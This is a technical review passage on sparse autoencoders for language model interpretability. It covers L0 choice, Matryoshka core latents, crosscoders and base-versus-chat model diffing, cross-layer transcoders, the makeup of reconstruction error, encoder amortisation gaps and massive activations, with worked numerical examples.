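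The right L0 for a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the similarity between latent directions. Mixed latents share components, which makes their directions more similar. In tests on artificial data, the average similarity between pairs of directions was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen by this method matches the one with the best sparse-probing performance. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use have an L0 that is too low. The main support for applying the method to real models is its agreement with probing, which performed better than the alternatives in the later audit.

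Matryoshka's advantage may therefore come partly from correcting for an L0 that is too low. In SAEBench, raising L0 reduces absorption, and Matryoshka's lead often disappears above an L0 of 200. A researcher who can accept 200 active latents may get much of the benefit from an ordinary design, with a smaller loss gap. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso focus on BatchTopK and JumpReLU, so their experiments don't show whether nested prefixes reduce this kind of mixing or make it worse by forcing a few latents to stand in for many.

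### Keeping latents from one run to the next

Matryoshka training also does not make an autoencoder's latents repeatable. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out that latents within a prefix can still be redundant or composite, and that useful ones may not reappear in another training run or at another L0. Chanin's audit cites Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose's finding that two runs of the same sparse autoencoder with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. An explanation based on one run's latents may therefore have no counterpart in another run.

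Their remedy is to carry a core of useful latents from run to run. They started with SAEBench's Matryoshka autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and estimated how much each latent in the shortest prefix affected the language model's next-token loss by multiplying the latent's value by the slope of the loss along its direction. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total estimated effect, froze those latents' encoder weights, reset everything else and trained again. They ran seven rounds, and 197 latents were selected in both of the last two.

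New autoencoders built around these 197 latents matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka ones on several SAEBench measures, particularly absorption and RAVEL, but their automated interpretability dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. The core latents in the main version do not count towards the sparsity limit, which makes the comparison uneven, but a version that applied the limit to all latents showed similar trends. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling froze a random core of the same size. Training drove its activity towards zero, so the selected latents must be useful for reconstruction.

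The method also depends heavily on L0. Few core latents survived from one round to the next when k was between 20 and 80, and training could collapse when k was 640, so the main runs used 320. The result is also modest in scale, since the 197 latents make up 0.3% of the dictionary and took seven full training runs to find. All seven runs trace back to one starting autoencoder, with frozen encoder weights passed from each run to the next, so a different starting point might lead to a different core.

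## Crosscoders

All the designs covered so far work on one layer at a time. To follow a concept through a whole model, a researcher has to train an autoencoder for every layer and then match the latents across dictionaries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) proposed the crosscoder in a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct several layers together. It can also compare two models by reconstructing one layer from each.

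### One code for several layers

A feature can belong to several layers because an early layer computes it and it persists in the residual stream to the end, or because neighbouring MLPs each compute part of it.

Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example with five layers. Two features are present in all five, and the model combines them into a third feature, present in the last three layers. Separate autoencoders for each layer need 13 latents to represent this (5 + 5 + 3), while an ideal crosscoder needs three, one per feature.

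Write xₗ for the activation at layer l. Each layer has its own encoder matrix Eₗ, decoder matrix Dₗ and offset bₗ, but all the layers share the latents z:

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + c)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + bₗ

In a crosscoder, each latent has one value per token and a separate direction for each layer. The separate directions mattered because, in a trained crosscoder, most latents' directions changed substantially across layers. These latents were also strongest at one layer and weakened before and after it, often gradually.

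The loss is

Σₗ ‖xₗ − x̂ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ × (Σₗ ‖dᵢₗ‖)

where dᵢₗ is the direction of latent i at layer l. The penalty multiplies each latent's value by the summed length of its directions. Rescaling the directions therefore cannot shrink the penalty, so a crosscoder does not need the baseline's rule that every direction has length one.

Summing the lengths favours latents that write to few layers. If one latent has a direction of length 2 at one layer and another has a direction of length 1 at each of four layers, the squared lengths add up to 4 for both. The lengths themselves add up to 2 and 4, so the latent that covers four layers incurs twice the penalty. The square root of the summed squares would be 2 for both. Lindsey and colleagues note that this alternative gives a better trade-off between squared error and the number of active latents in the shared code. They preferred the sum because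 it makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders and helps to reveal latents that belong to a single layer or model.

### Counting active latents

L0 means something different for a crosscoder. Suppose that twelve separate autoencoders each use 50 latents per token, and that one crosscoder over the same twelve layers uses 100:

| | Twelve autoencoders | One crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
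| Active latents in total | 600 | 100 |
| Active latents that write to any one layer | 50 | up to 100 |
| Pairs of an active latent and a layer it writes to | 600 | up to 1,200 |

The crosscoder uses a sixth as many latents to describe the whole model, but it may use twice as many to describe any one layer. The two designs are equally sparse at each layer only if a crosscoder latent writes to six of the twelve layers on average. The total count matters most for tracing a computation through the model, while the count at a single layer matters for studying that layer.

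A crosscoder and an ordinary autoencoder that both have an L0 of 100 shouldn't be compared on the same sparsity-fidelity frontier, because the crosscoder has to reconstruct twelve layers' activations from its 100 latents and the autoencoder only one layer's. How much harder this is depends on how much the activations have in common. It would be no harder if all twelve were the same, but if they had nothing in common, each layer would get only about eight latents of its own.

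### Comparisons with single-layer autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. They measured the training loss of both, which is the squared error plus the sparsity penalty, summed over layers. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss. But a crosscoder latent has weights at all 18 layers, so training it takes 18 times as much compute as training a latent in a single-layer autoencoder. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

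They also plotted squared error against the total number of active latents across all layers, and the crosscoder had much lower error for the same total. Some of this advantage comes from the way latents are counted, because a feature that persists through the whole model is counted 18 times for the 18 autoencoders but only once for the crosscoder. The result is good evidence that layers share a lot of structure, but it doesn't show that a crosscoder describes any single layer better.

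Limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers reduced compute, but the result was only about as good as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute.

Independent researchers have found larger reconstruction errors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, compared a crosscoder with several other designs on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. Their own design, RouteSAE, has a small router that picks one layer for each token and a single TopK autoencoder that reconstructs the activation from that layer. The normalised errors barely changed with L0:

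| Design | Activations to reconstruct for each token | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Layer 11 | 0.15 |
| RouteSAE | One layer between 3 and 11, chosen by the router | 0.18 |
| ReLU and gated | Layer 11 | 0.25 |
| Crosscoder | All layers from 3 to 11 | 0.35 |

These designs perform tasks of very different difficulty. With 64 active latents, the TopK autoencoder can use all 64 for layer 11, while the crosscoder must use them to reconstruct nine layers. Nine separate TopK autoencoders, one per layer, would have 576 active latents in total. RouteSAE reconstructs only one activation per token, and because its router is trained on the reconstruction error, it can favour layers that are easier to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing normalised errors between designs with different inputs.

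The crosscoder may also perform better than this figure suggests. No official code existed, so Shi and colleagues wrote their own version, and they caution that it may not show what the design can do. They trained all their autoencoders on only 100 million tokens. Their gated autoencoders did no better than their ReLU ones, whereas gated autoencoders did much better than ReLU ones in the larger experiments of Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Short training or poor tuning may therefore have affected several designs. Shi and colleagues left the crosscoder out of their KL divergence test because it produces several reconstructions at once.

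A closer match comes from Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*. They trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight places in the middle of four language models, with 16,384 latents, and compared them with autoencoders for single layers that had the same training settings. They used BatchTopK with k = 64 and also tested their own design, the factorised crosscoder. The table gives the share of variance that each design left unexplained:

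| Model | Single-layer autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Factorised crosscoder | Factorised, with layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.4% | 13.0% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.2% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.0% | 21.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

The standard crosscoder leaves 43% to 76% more variance unexplained than the single-layer autoencoders, while the factorised version roughly matches them. If each autoencoder also has 64 active latents, as the shared settings imply, eight of them together use 512 active latents, compared with 64 for the factorised crosscoder.

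The factorised design changes how the weights depend on the layer. A standard crosscoder learns a separate matrix for each layer, with nothing to link them. Demou and colleagues instead compute every weight from three small matrices, one for the latent, one for the dimension of the activation and one for the layer:

weight = trace(A_dimension × B_latent × C_layer)

All latents use the same set of C matrices, so training on one latent also adjusts how the others vary across layers. The small matrices are sized so that the factorised and standard crosscoders have the same number of parameters.

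A standard crosscoder could represent any weights the factorised one learns, because its own weights are unrestricted. Its larger error must therefore come at least partly from training, and cannot be an unavoidable result of sharing one code between layers. This makes the 2026 result encouraging for crosscoders in general. However, the result rests on one training run per model and design, and the factorised crosscoder compares less favourably on Gemma-2-2B by squared error than by explained variance. Its squared error is 2.03, against 1.58 for the single-layer autoencoders.

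Demou and colleagues also question whether standard crosscoder latents span layers. They set the input from one layer to zero, measured how much a latent's value changed, and repeated this for each layer. Dividing the sum of these changes by the largest one gives a score between 1, where the latent depends on one layer, and 8, where it depends equally on all eight. For example, if the changes were 80%, 40%, 40% and zero for the rest, the score would be 2. Standard crosscoders averaged about 2 on Pythia-410M, even though the same calculation using the lengths of the decoder directions gave more than 7.

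This does not prove that the latents are local, because the residual stream carries the same information through many layers, and an encoder may need only one layer to detect a feature present in all eight. Still, it shows that decoder lengths are a poor guide to where a latent gets its information. Layer masking, which hides each layer from the encoder 5% of the time but still requires the decoder to reconstruct it, roughly doubled the factorised crosscoder's score and slightly reduced its explained variance.

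Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, give each layer its own latents rather than a shared code, and train the latents at one layer to predict those at the next. Training starts at the last layer, using KL divergence from the model's output, and works backwards to the first. On eight language models, with 32 active latents, replacing one layer at a time gave an average KL divergence of 0.048, compared with 0.052 for end-to-end autoencoders. Designs trained only on reconstruction generally had higher divergence.

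Sparse-to-sparse training improves only slightly on end-to-end training, and end-to-end training was better on Pythia-410M, at 0.053 compared with 0.056. Its clearer advantage is speed, as it took well under half as long. It also produced more concentrated links between layers. On GPT-2 small, the five strongest links from a latent to the next layer made up 50% of the total link weight, compared with 35% for crosscoders and 25% for TopK autoencoders. Since sparse-to-sparse training optimises for predictable links, Kaneko and colleagues treat this result mainly as a check that the training worked.

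### Comparing two models

Companies usually fine-tune a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model. A crosscoder trained on both models can show what fine-tuning changed. If a latent's decoder vector for the base model has length zero, the natural reading is that fine-tuning created the concept the latent represents.

Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with 1 million latents to compare the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by the relative lengths of their directions in the two models. Most had directions of similar length in both, and between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. Most of these exclusive latents were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents tend to activate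 often and to mix several concepts.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can produce such latents even when the concept exists in both models. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and strength g in the base model. Let C and B be the strengths that the crosscoder reconstructs, each equal to the latent's value times the length of its direction in that model. Training minimises

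(1 − C)² + (g − B)² + λ(C + B)

Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and strength g in the base model. The crosscoder reconstructs these strengths as C and B. As in an ordinary autoencoder, a sparsity penalty with weight λ makes both too low by λ/2, except that B is zero if g is at most λ/2. With λ = 0.6 and g = 0.3, C is 0.7 and B is 0. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

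A concept can also look exclusive to one model when it is equally strong in both. One shared latent with value 1 and directions of length 1 in both models adds 2λ to the loss. A pair of latents with the same value and length that always activate together, one with a direction only in the chat model and one with a direction only in the base model, also adds 2λ. Because the penalty is the same, the crosscoder can learn two apparently exclusive latents for a concept that both models have. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two directions.

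BatchTopK reduces both problems. It selects latents by their activation multiplied by the summed length of their decoder directions, but it does not penalise that length, so a weak direction in the base model can survive. It also discourages splitting a shared latent into two, because the pair would take up two of the selected places instead of one.

Minder and colleagues tested this on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, with an L0 of 100 for both kinds of crosscoder. For each latent that seemed exclusive to the chat model, they estimated the ratio of its strength in the base model's activations to its strength in the chat model's. They did this separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction, where a high ratio suggests a split concept, and for the reconstruction error, where a high ratio suggests complete shrinkage. They accepted a latent as specific to the chat model if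 the ratio was below 0.5 in the reconstruction and below 0.2 in the error. Most of the 3,176 candidates from the L1 crosscoder failed, while most from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Results were similar for chat models from the Llama 3 family.

Changing the penalty did not help the crosscoder capture more of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the difference between the crosscoder's two reconstructions, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. Compared with using the base activation alone, this reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's output by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The figures were almost identical for both crosscoders. The crosscoders may still differ in how well they reconstruct activations, because errors common to both models cancel in the subtraction.

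The reconstruction errors also contained a large part of the difference between the base and chat models. Over whole responses, adding the chat model's error to the base model's reconstruction came slightly closer to the chat model's output than using the difference the crosscoder captured. Near the start of the response, adding the error did more than twice as badly as using the captured difference.

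BatchTopK made it easier to identify the latents that matter. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by how specific they were to the chat model, as measured by the lengths of their directions. The top half reduced KL divergence near the start of the response by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. Two crosscoders can therefore capture a similar amount of the model's behaviour but lead to very different conclusions about what fine-tuning changed.

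### Replacing every layer at once

The crosscoders described so far can't replace the model's layers in a single run. Their latents depend on activations from every layer, so reconstructing layer 2 may require the activation at layer 12, which the model has not yet computed. A researcher could run the original model first and insert the reconstructions in a second run, but the early layers would then contain information from later layers, which could make the loss gap look too small.

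Lindsey and colleagues avoided this with a version in which each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. It needed three to four times as many latents as the full crosscoder to perform as well.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a related design to replace every MLP in a model. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it stands in for the MLP's computation as well as describing its result. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP there and of every later MLP:

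zₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗz₁ + D₂ₗz₂ + … + Dₗₗzₗ

Here ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output at layer l, and Dₘₗ is the decoder from layer m to layer l. A model with 17 MLPs needs 153 decoders, compared with 17 for separate transcoders. The sparsity penalty joins all of a latent's decoder directions into one vector and uses that vector's length. This is the square-root version of the crosscoder penalty, and it penalizes a latent that writes to many layers less than summing the lengths would.

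Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders on an 18-layer model with 17 MLPs and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then replaced every MLP output in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's prediction and kept the original attention blocks. With the largest transcoder, which had 10 million latents, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. Agreement rose with the number of latents and was higher than with separate transcoders.

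The 50% figure covers only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowers the score, because a small error can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. But the attention blocks remain intact, so the test covers only part of the model. Agreement on the top token also doesn't measure the probabilities of the other tokens, so it can't be converted into a loss gap or compute recovered.

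Even so, the result shows how small errors can accumulate. If each of the 17 replacements independently preserved the right answer 96% of the time, all of them together would preserve it about half the time (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50). Real errors are not independent, and they may be worse in combination. Each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that earlier errors have changed. Ameisen and colleagues describe the gap between the two models as significant and note that errors can compound across layers. Inserting several residual-stream autoencoders at once causes the same problem.

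Kaneko and colleagues found that replacing all layers at once harmed the model's predictions less after sparse-to-sparse training than after ordinary transcoder training. Sparse-to-sparse training also did better than a control with the same amount of training but no sparse targets.

For their analyses of single prompts, Ameisen and colleagues correct for the gap by adding back the missing part of each MLP output and holding the attention patterns fixed. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence of fidelity. They appear in the resulting diagrams as error terms, with no explanation of where they came from. The diagrams are too large to read in full, and the standard way of simplifying them removes about 90% of their elements and 20% of the behaviour they explain.

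A cross-layer transcoder can predict every MLP output perfectly and still misdescribe the computation. Suppose one MLP computes feature B whenever feature A is present, and the next MLP computes feature C whenever B is present. A faithful description needs two active latents, one that reads A and writes B, and another that reads B and writes C. But a single latent could read A and write both B and C, with no error and a smaller sparsity penalty. The two descriptions differ in their predictions only when someone intervenes on the features. Removing B from the original model also removes C, but C remains when a single latent writes both.

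Ameisen and colleagues tested their diagrams by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects matched the diagrams' predictions. The effects generally matched qualitatively, with some deviations.

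## What the remaining error consists of

Every design so far leaves part of each activation unexplained. More latents will eventually recover that part if it consists of features that the dictionary is too small to contain. Otherwise, larger dictionaries will at some point stop reducing the loss gap.

### A floor in the scaling law

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders gives the normalised error for a dictionary of n latents with k active:

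error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k × ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first exponential depends on n, and it shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The other one is a floor that no number of latents can lower:

| Active latents | 131,072 latents | 16.8 million latents | 1 billion latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
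| 512 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The paper's formula has logarithms with no stated base, but they must be natural logarithms. With base 10, the formula would give an error of about 0.83 for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, whether 32 or 128 of them are active, but in real autoencoders the error falls as the number of active latents, k, rises.

With 32 active latents (k = 32) out of 16.8 million, two-thirds of the error is a floor that would remain however many latents were added. Halving the rest would take about 70 times as many latents. A trillion latents, which is within OpenAI's estimated range for a full map of a frontier model, would still leave an error of 0.22 at k = 32. Raising k from 32 to 512 lowers the floor by only about a fifth.

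These figures extrapolate a 2024 fit far beyond its data. The largest dictionary had 16 million latents, and the formula holds only while k is small. The floor can't be a strict limit, because an infinitely wide autoencoder would have no error. Over the tested range, an error that shrinks very slowly would look much the same as one that never shrinks. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor, but including one substantially improved their fits. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or in the extreme case unstructured noise, which a dictionary would learn extremely slowly.

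Larger language models not only need larger dictionaries for the same error; their error also falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error one can predict from the activation itself. They used released JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 and TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation:

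x − x̂ ≈ Bx

The linear error is Bx, the part of the autoencoder's error that a fixed matrix B can predict from the activation x. The rest is the nonlinear error. If an autoencoder has no latent for some direction, it always misses that part of the activation, so a fixed matrix can predict the resulting error. If it drops a feature only when the feature is weak, no fixed matrix can predict the error exactly.

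On held-out activations, B explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. Shrinkage cannot account for this, although the reconstructions were about 10% too short. An error caused by shrinkage would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

Wider dictionaries reduced the linear error. At the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60, they fitted a curve to the fraction of variance unexplained:

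unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

They put the nonlinear part at 0.122, which gives this breakdown:

| Part of the error | 16,384 latents | 1 million latents | Limit of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable with more latents | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Linear error that remains | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total | 0.311 | 0.219 | 0.186 |

For 60 active latents, the GPT-4 formula gives a floor of 0.189, which is close to 0.186. The match may be partly luck, since the models, designs and preprocessing all differ, but it makes the floor less likely to be specific to OpenAI's training recipe.

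To measure how much each part of the error affects the language model, the researchers added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction during the forward pass. Each reduced the loss gap roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps reduced it slightly more than its size would predict. On the fitted curve, the nonlinear part makes up 56% of the error for a dictionary with a million latents. Eliminating the rest of the error would therefore still leave roughly half of the loss gap.

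Some evidence suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are modest and come from a single starting autoencoder. The results also suggest that the nonlinear error is not pure noise, because a sparse dictionary can explain about 41% of its variance.

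The same tokens tend to have high error at every dictionary size, and a small autoencoder's error on a token predicts a larger one's well. Some of the missing information is available elsewhere in the model. Autoencoder outputs from the preceding residual stream, attention block and MLP each predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20. This gain is small, but it gives some support to designs that use several layers, such as crosscoders.

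The claim that nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries grow is the weakest part of the argument. It held at the two middle layers with the most autoencoders available, but at other layers the error seemed to fall somewhat. The error also falls when more latents are active, as one would expect if L0 is too low in the sense that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe.

### Why autoencoder errors do more harm than random ones

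In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens of text. He replaced each activation x with either its reconstruction x̂ or a random point at the same distance from x, then measured the KL divergence of the model's output from its original output. The divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

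Shrinkage did not explain the residual-stream result. The build-up of errors across a text did not explain it either, because the ratio stayed above two when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token. He concluded that autoencoders make systematic errors, so reducing their reconstruction error might not make them more faithful.

But a random direction is a weak baseline. Suppose that 90% of the variation in a 768-dimensional activation lies in 50 dimensions, and that the later layers mostly respond to those. A random error would have about 6.5% (50/768) of its squared length in those dimensions. An error made of missing pieces of real activations would have about 90% there, so it would do more harm than a random error of the same size, even if the autoencoder had no flaw other than the size of its error.

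Lee and Heimersheim tested this explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They first confirmed Gurnee's result with random directions. They then moved activations along the difference between two other activations, which were either real or artificially generated with the same mean and covariance as real ones. These shifts generally raised KL divergence about as much as autoencoder errors of equal length. At layer 6 the match was nearly exact for autoencoders with a range of L0 values, but it varied considerably across layers.

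Most of the excess harm therefore seems to come from errors in directions where activations normally vary. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappears under the better comparison, which is a little too strong given the differences between layers. Gurnee's practical warning still holds, because an autoencoder with a normalised error of 0.2 damages the model more than the same amount of random noise.

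### Codes that a one-pass encoder misses

A standard encoder computes all its latents in one pass. This is fast, but another method might find a better sparse code for the same activation with the same dictionary. The difference is the amortisation gap, which *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes as what is given up for the encoder's speed.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that this gap cannot be zero when a dictionary has more latents than dimensions and the encoder must handle every combination of two or more active latents. The theorem covers cases where the activation contains enough information to recover the code.

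The dictionary from the beginning of this report, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), gives an idea of why. For an activation (x₁, x₂) with positive entries, the exact code with the smallest sum of latent values sets latent 3 to

min(x₁/0.6, x₂/0.8)

and uses latent 1 or 2 for the remainder. For (3, 5), latent 3 is 5 and latent 2 is 1. For (6, 4), latent 3 is again 5 and latent 1 is 3.

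A ReLU encoder computes latent 3 from a single weighted sum, so wherever the latent is active, its value is a linear function of x₁ and x₂. A linear function cannot equal the smaller of two different linear functions everywhere. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU encoders have the same limitation because they also compute the values of active latents from a weighted sum. An encoder with a hidden layer can solve the problem exactly, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

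The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap on real activations. To measure it, O'Neill and colleagues trained three autoencoders with 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small:

| Encoder | Normalised error | L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map and a ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% |
| Iterative search, 100 steps per batch | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% |

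The MLP encoder had 10% less error than the standard one, with 13% fewer active latents. The iterative search had higher error, but it also used about half as many active latents (after the researchers discarded tiny values), so the higher error doesn't show that it was worse. All three used an L1 penalty, and the paper reports no loss gaps for them, so the benefit for a TopK or JumpReLU autoencoder is unknown.

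Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder because a powerful one might find features that the language model cannot use. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a model builds its activations over many layers of nonlinear computation, so a simple encoder is too restrictive. They also found that latents from the MLP encoder were easier to describe, with a median score of 0.83 on an automated test, compared with about 0.6 for the standard encoder. These scores address the worry that a stronger encoder would produce latents that are hard to describe, but they don't show that the model uses those latents.

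Engels and colleagues tested a better encoder on Gemma 2 9B by keeping each trained dictionary and replacing its encoder with gradient pursuit, using the same number of active latents for every token. Unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, while the nonlinear part fell only from 0.122 to 0.117. The fitted limit fell further, from 0.186 to 0.136, but the new curve also approaches its limit more slowly, so these limits depend heavily on the fit. The brief fine-tuning described earlier may remove some of the same linear error, since much of what it corrects is also simple.

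This test may underestimate what a better encoder could do, because the dictionary had been trained with a weak encoder. O'Neill and colleagues found, in small artificial datasets, that improving the codes after training made little difference when the autoencoder also had to learn its dictionary. Sparse coding, which used iterative search throughout training, matched the true codes more than 10% better and learned a better dictionary.

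*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds the search into training by using matching pursuit as the encoder. At each step, the encoder finds the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the remaining activation, sets the latent to that inner product, and subtracts its contribution. Unlike the orthogonal version described earlier, it does not readjust the values of the latents already chosen.

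For (3, 5), the inner products with the three directions are 3, 5 and 5.8. Matching pursuit first picks latent 3 at 5.8, which leaves a residual of (−0.48, 0.36) and a squared error of 0.36. It then picks latent 2 at 0.36, which reduces the error to 0.23, compared with about 1.6 for the standard encoder in the earlier example. The same two latents could reconstruct the input exactly, but matching pursuit doesn't find that code because it doesn't go back to correct the value of latent 3.

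On four image models, the matching-pursuit autoencoder explained more variance than standard designs at similar sparsity. Extra steps never increase its error, so researchers can choose the number of active latents after training. The evidence on language is much more limited and comes from a model with about a million parameters trained on children's stories. On that model, the matching-pursuit autoencoder's error kept falling beyond the L0 used in training, while a TopK autoencoder's error rose sharply.

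The paper suggests that matching pursuit may recover some of the nonlinear error, because the remainder at each step depends on the latents already chosen. The method's better reconstructions are only indirect evidence for this. It is also slow, since each active latent requires another search through the dictionary. It could plausibly reduce the error that a one-pass encoder causes, but its effect on the loss gap of a large language model has not yet been measured.

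### A few very large activations

Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. These values are mostly independent of the text and attract attention from later tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that massive activations can concentrate 70% to 99.9% of a middle layer's variance along a single direction.

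An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well gets a very low normalised error, however badly it does on the rest. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained variance elsewhere ≈ total unexplained variance / (1 − w)

If one direction holds 99% of the variance (w = 0.99), an autoencoder could leave only 1% of the total unexplained and still explain nothing outside that direction. In the paper's real example, TopK autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

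Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back unchanged to the reconstruction. With 64 active latents, this reduced the error elsewhere by 33.9% on Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% on the other models they tested. The loss gap fell by up to 44%. On tokens with massive activations, a standard TopK autoencoder used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions that overlap with the dominant one, so the change frees them for other features. The corrected design stores one extra number per token. With k reduced to 63 to compensate, most of the improvement remained in the four models they checked.

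Massive activations also make TopK latents less repeatable across training runs. Suppose the dominant part of an activation is (10, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0) can represent it with a value of 10, but so can two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a value of 6.25. Both versions have zero error, so TopK training favors neither if there are latents to spare. An L1 penalty favors the single latent, because its value of 10 is less than the pair's total of 12.5. In GPT-2, adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another training run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than a 1% change in error or L0. Newer designs dropped the L1 penalty because it causes shrinkage, but it can also make latents more repeatable, which fidelity measures do not capture.

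Preprocessing can remove much of the distortion in the error score. For OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is 10.9 times the overall unexplained share when measured on the original activations, but 1.03 times after the normalisation that Gao and colleagues apply to each token. The ratio is also close to 1 for the Gemma and Llama autoencoders that Engels and colleagues studied. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain the floors found in those studies, although they can make error scores from different models impossible to compare.

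Removing the dominant direction still leaves a lot of error. Before this correction, standard autoencoders left 12–33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, and on most models the correction reduced that share only slightly. These autoencoders were small and trained on only 5 million distinct tokens, so larger ones would probably do better.

### Features that are not single directions

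A sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction with a variable strength, but some features do not fit this description. Work led by Engels found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* mentions the days of the week as a concept that needs several dimensions. Researchers call a curved set of points, such as a circle, a manifold.

Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder can activate only one latent at a time to represent it. With eight evenly spaced directions, the average squared error is about 0.05. With 16, it is about 0.013, so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. If two latents can be active, the two nearest a point can reconstruct it exactly. To reduce the error, the autoencoder therefore has to use either more of its dictionary or a higher L0 for this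 one feature, and no single latent represents the whole circle.

The cost grows quickly for features with more dimensions. If one latent at a time has to cover a manifold of d dimensions, the squared error falls roughly as m^(−2/d), where m is the number of latents devoted to it:

| Dimensions of the manifold | Fall in error from ten times as many latents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 4.5% |

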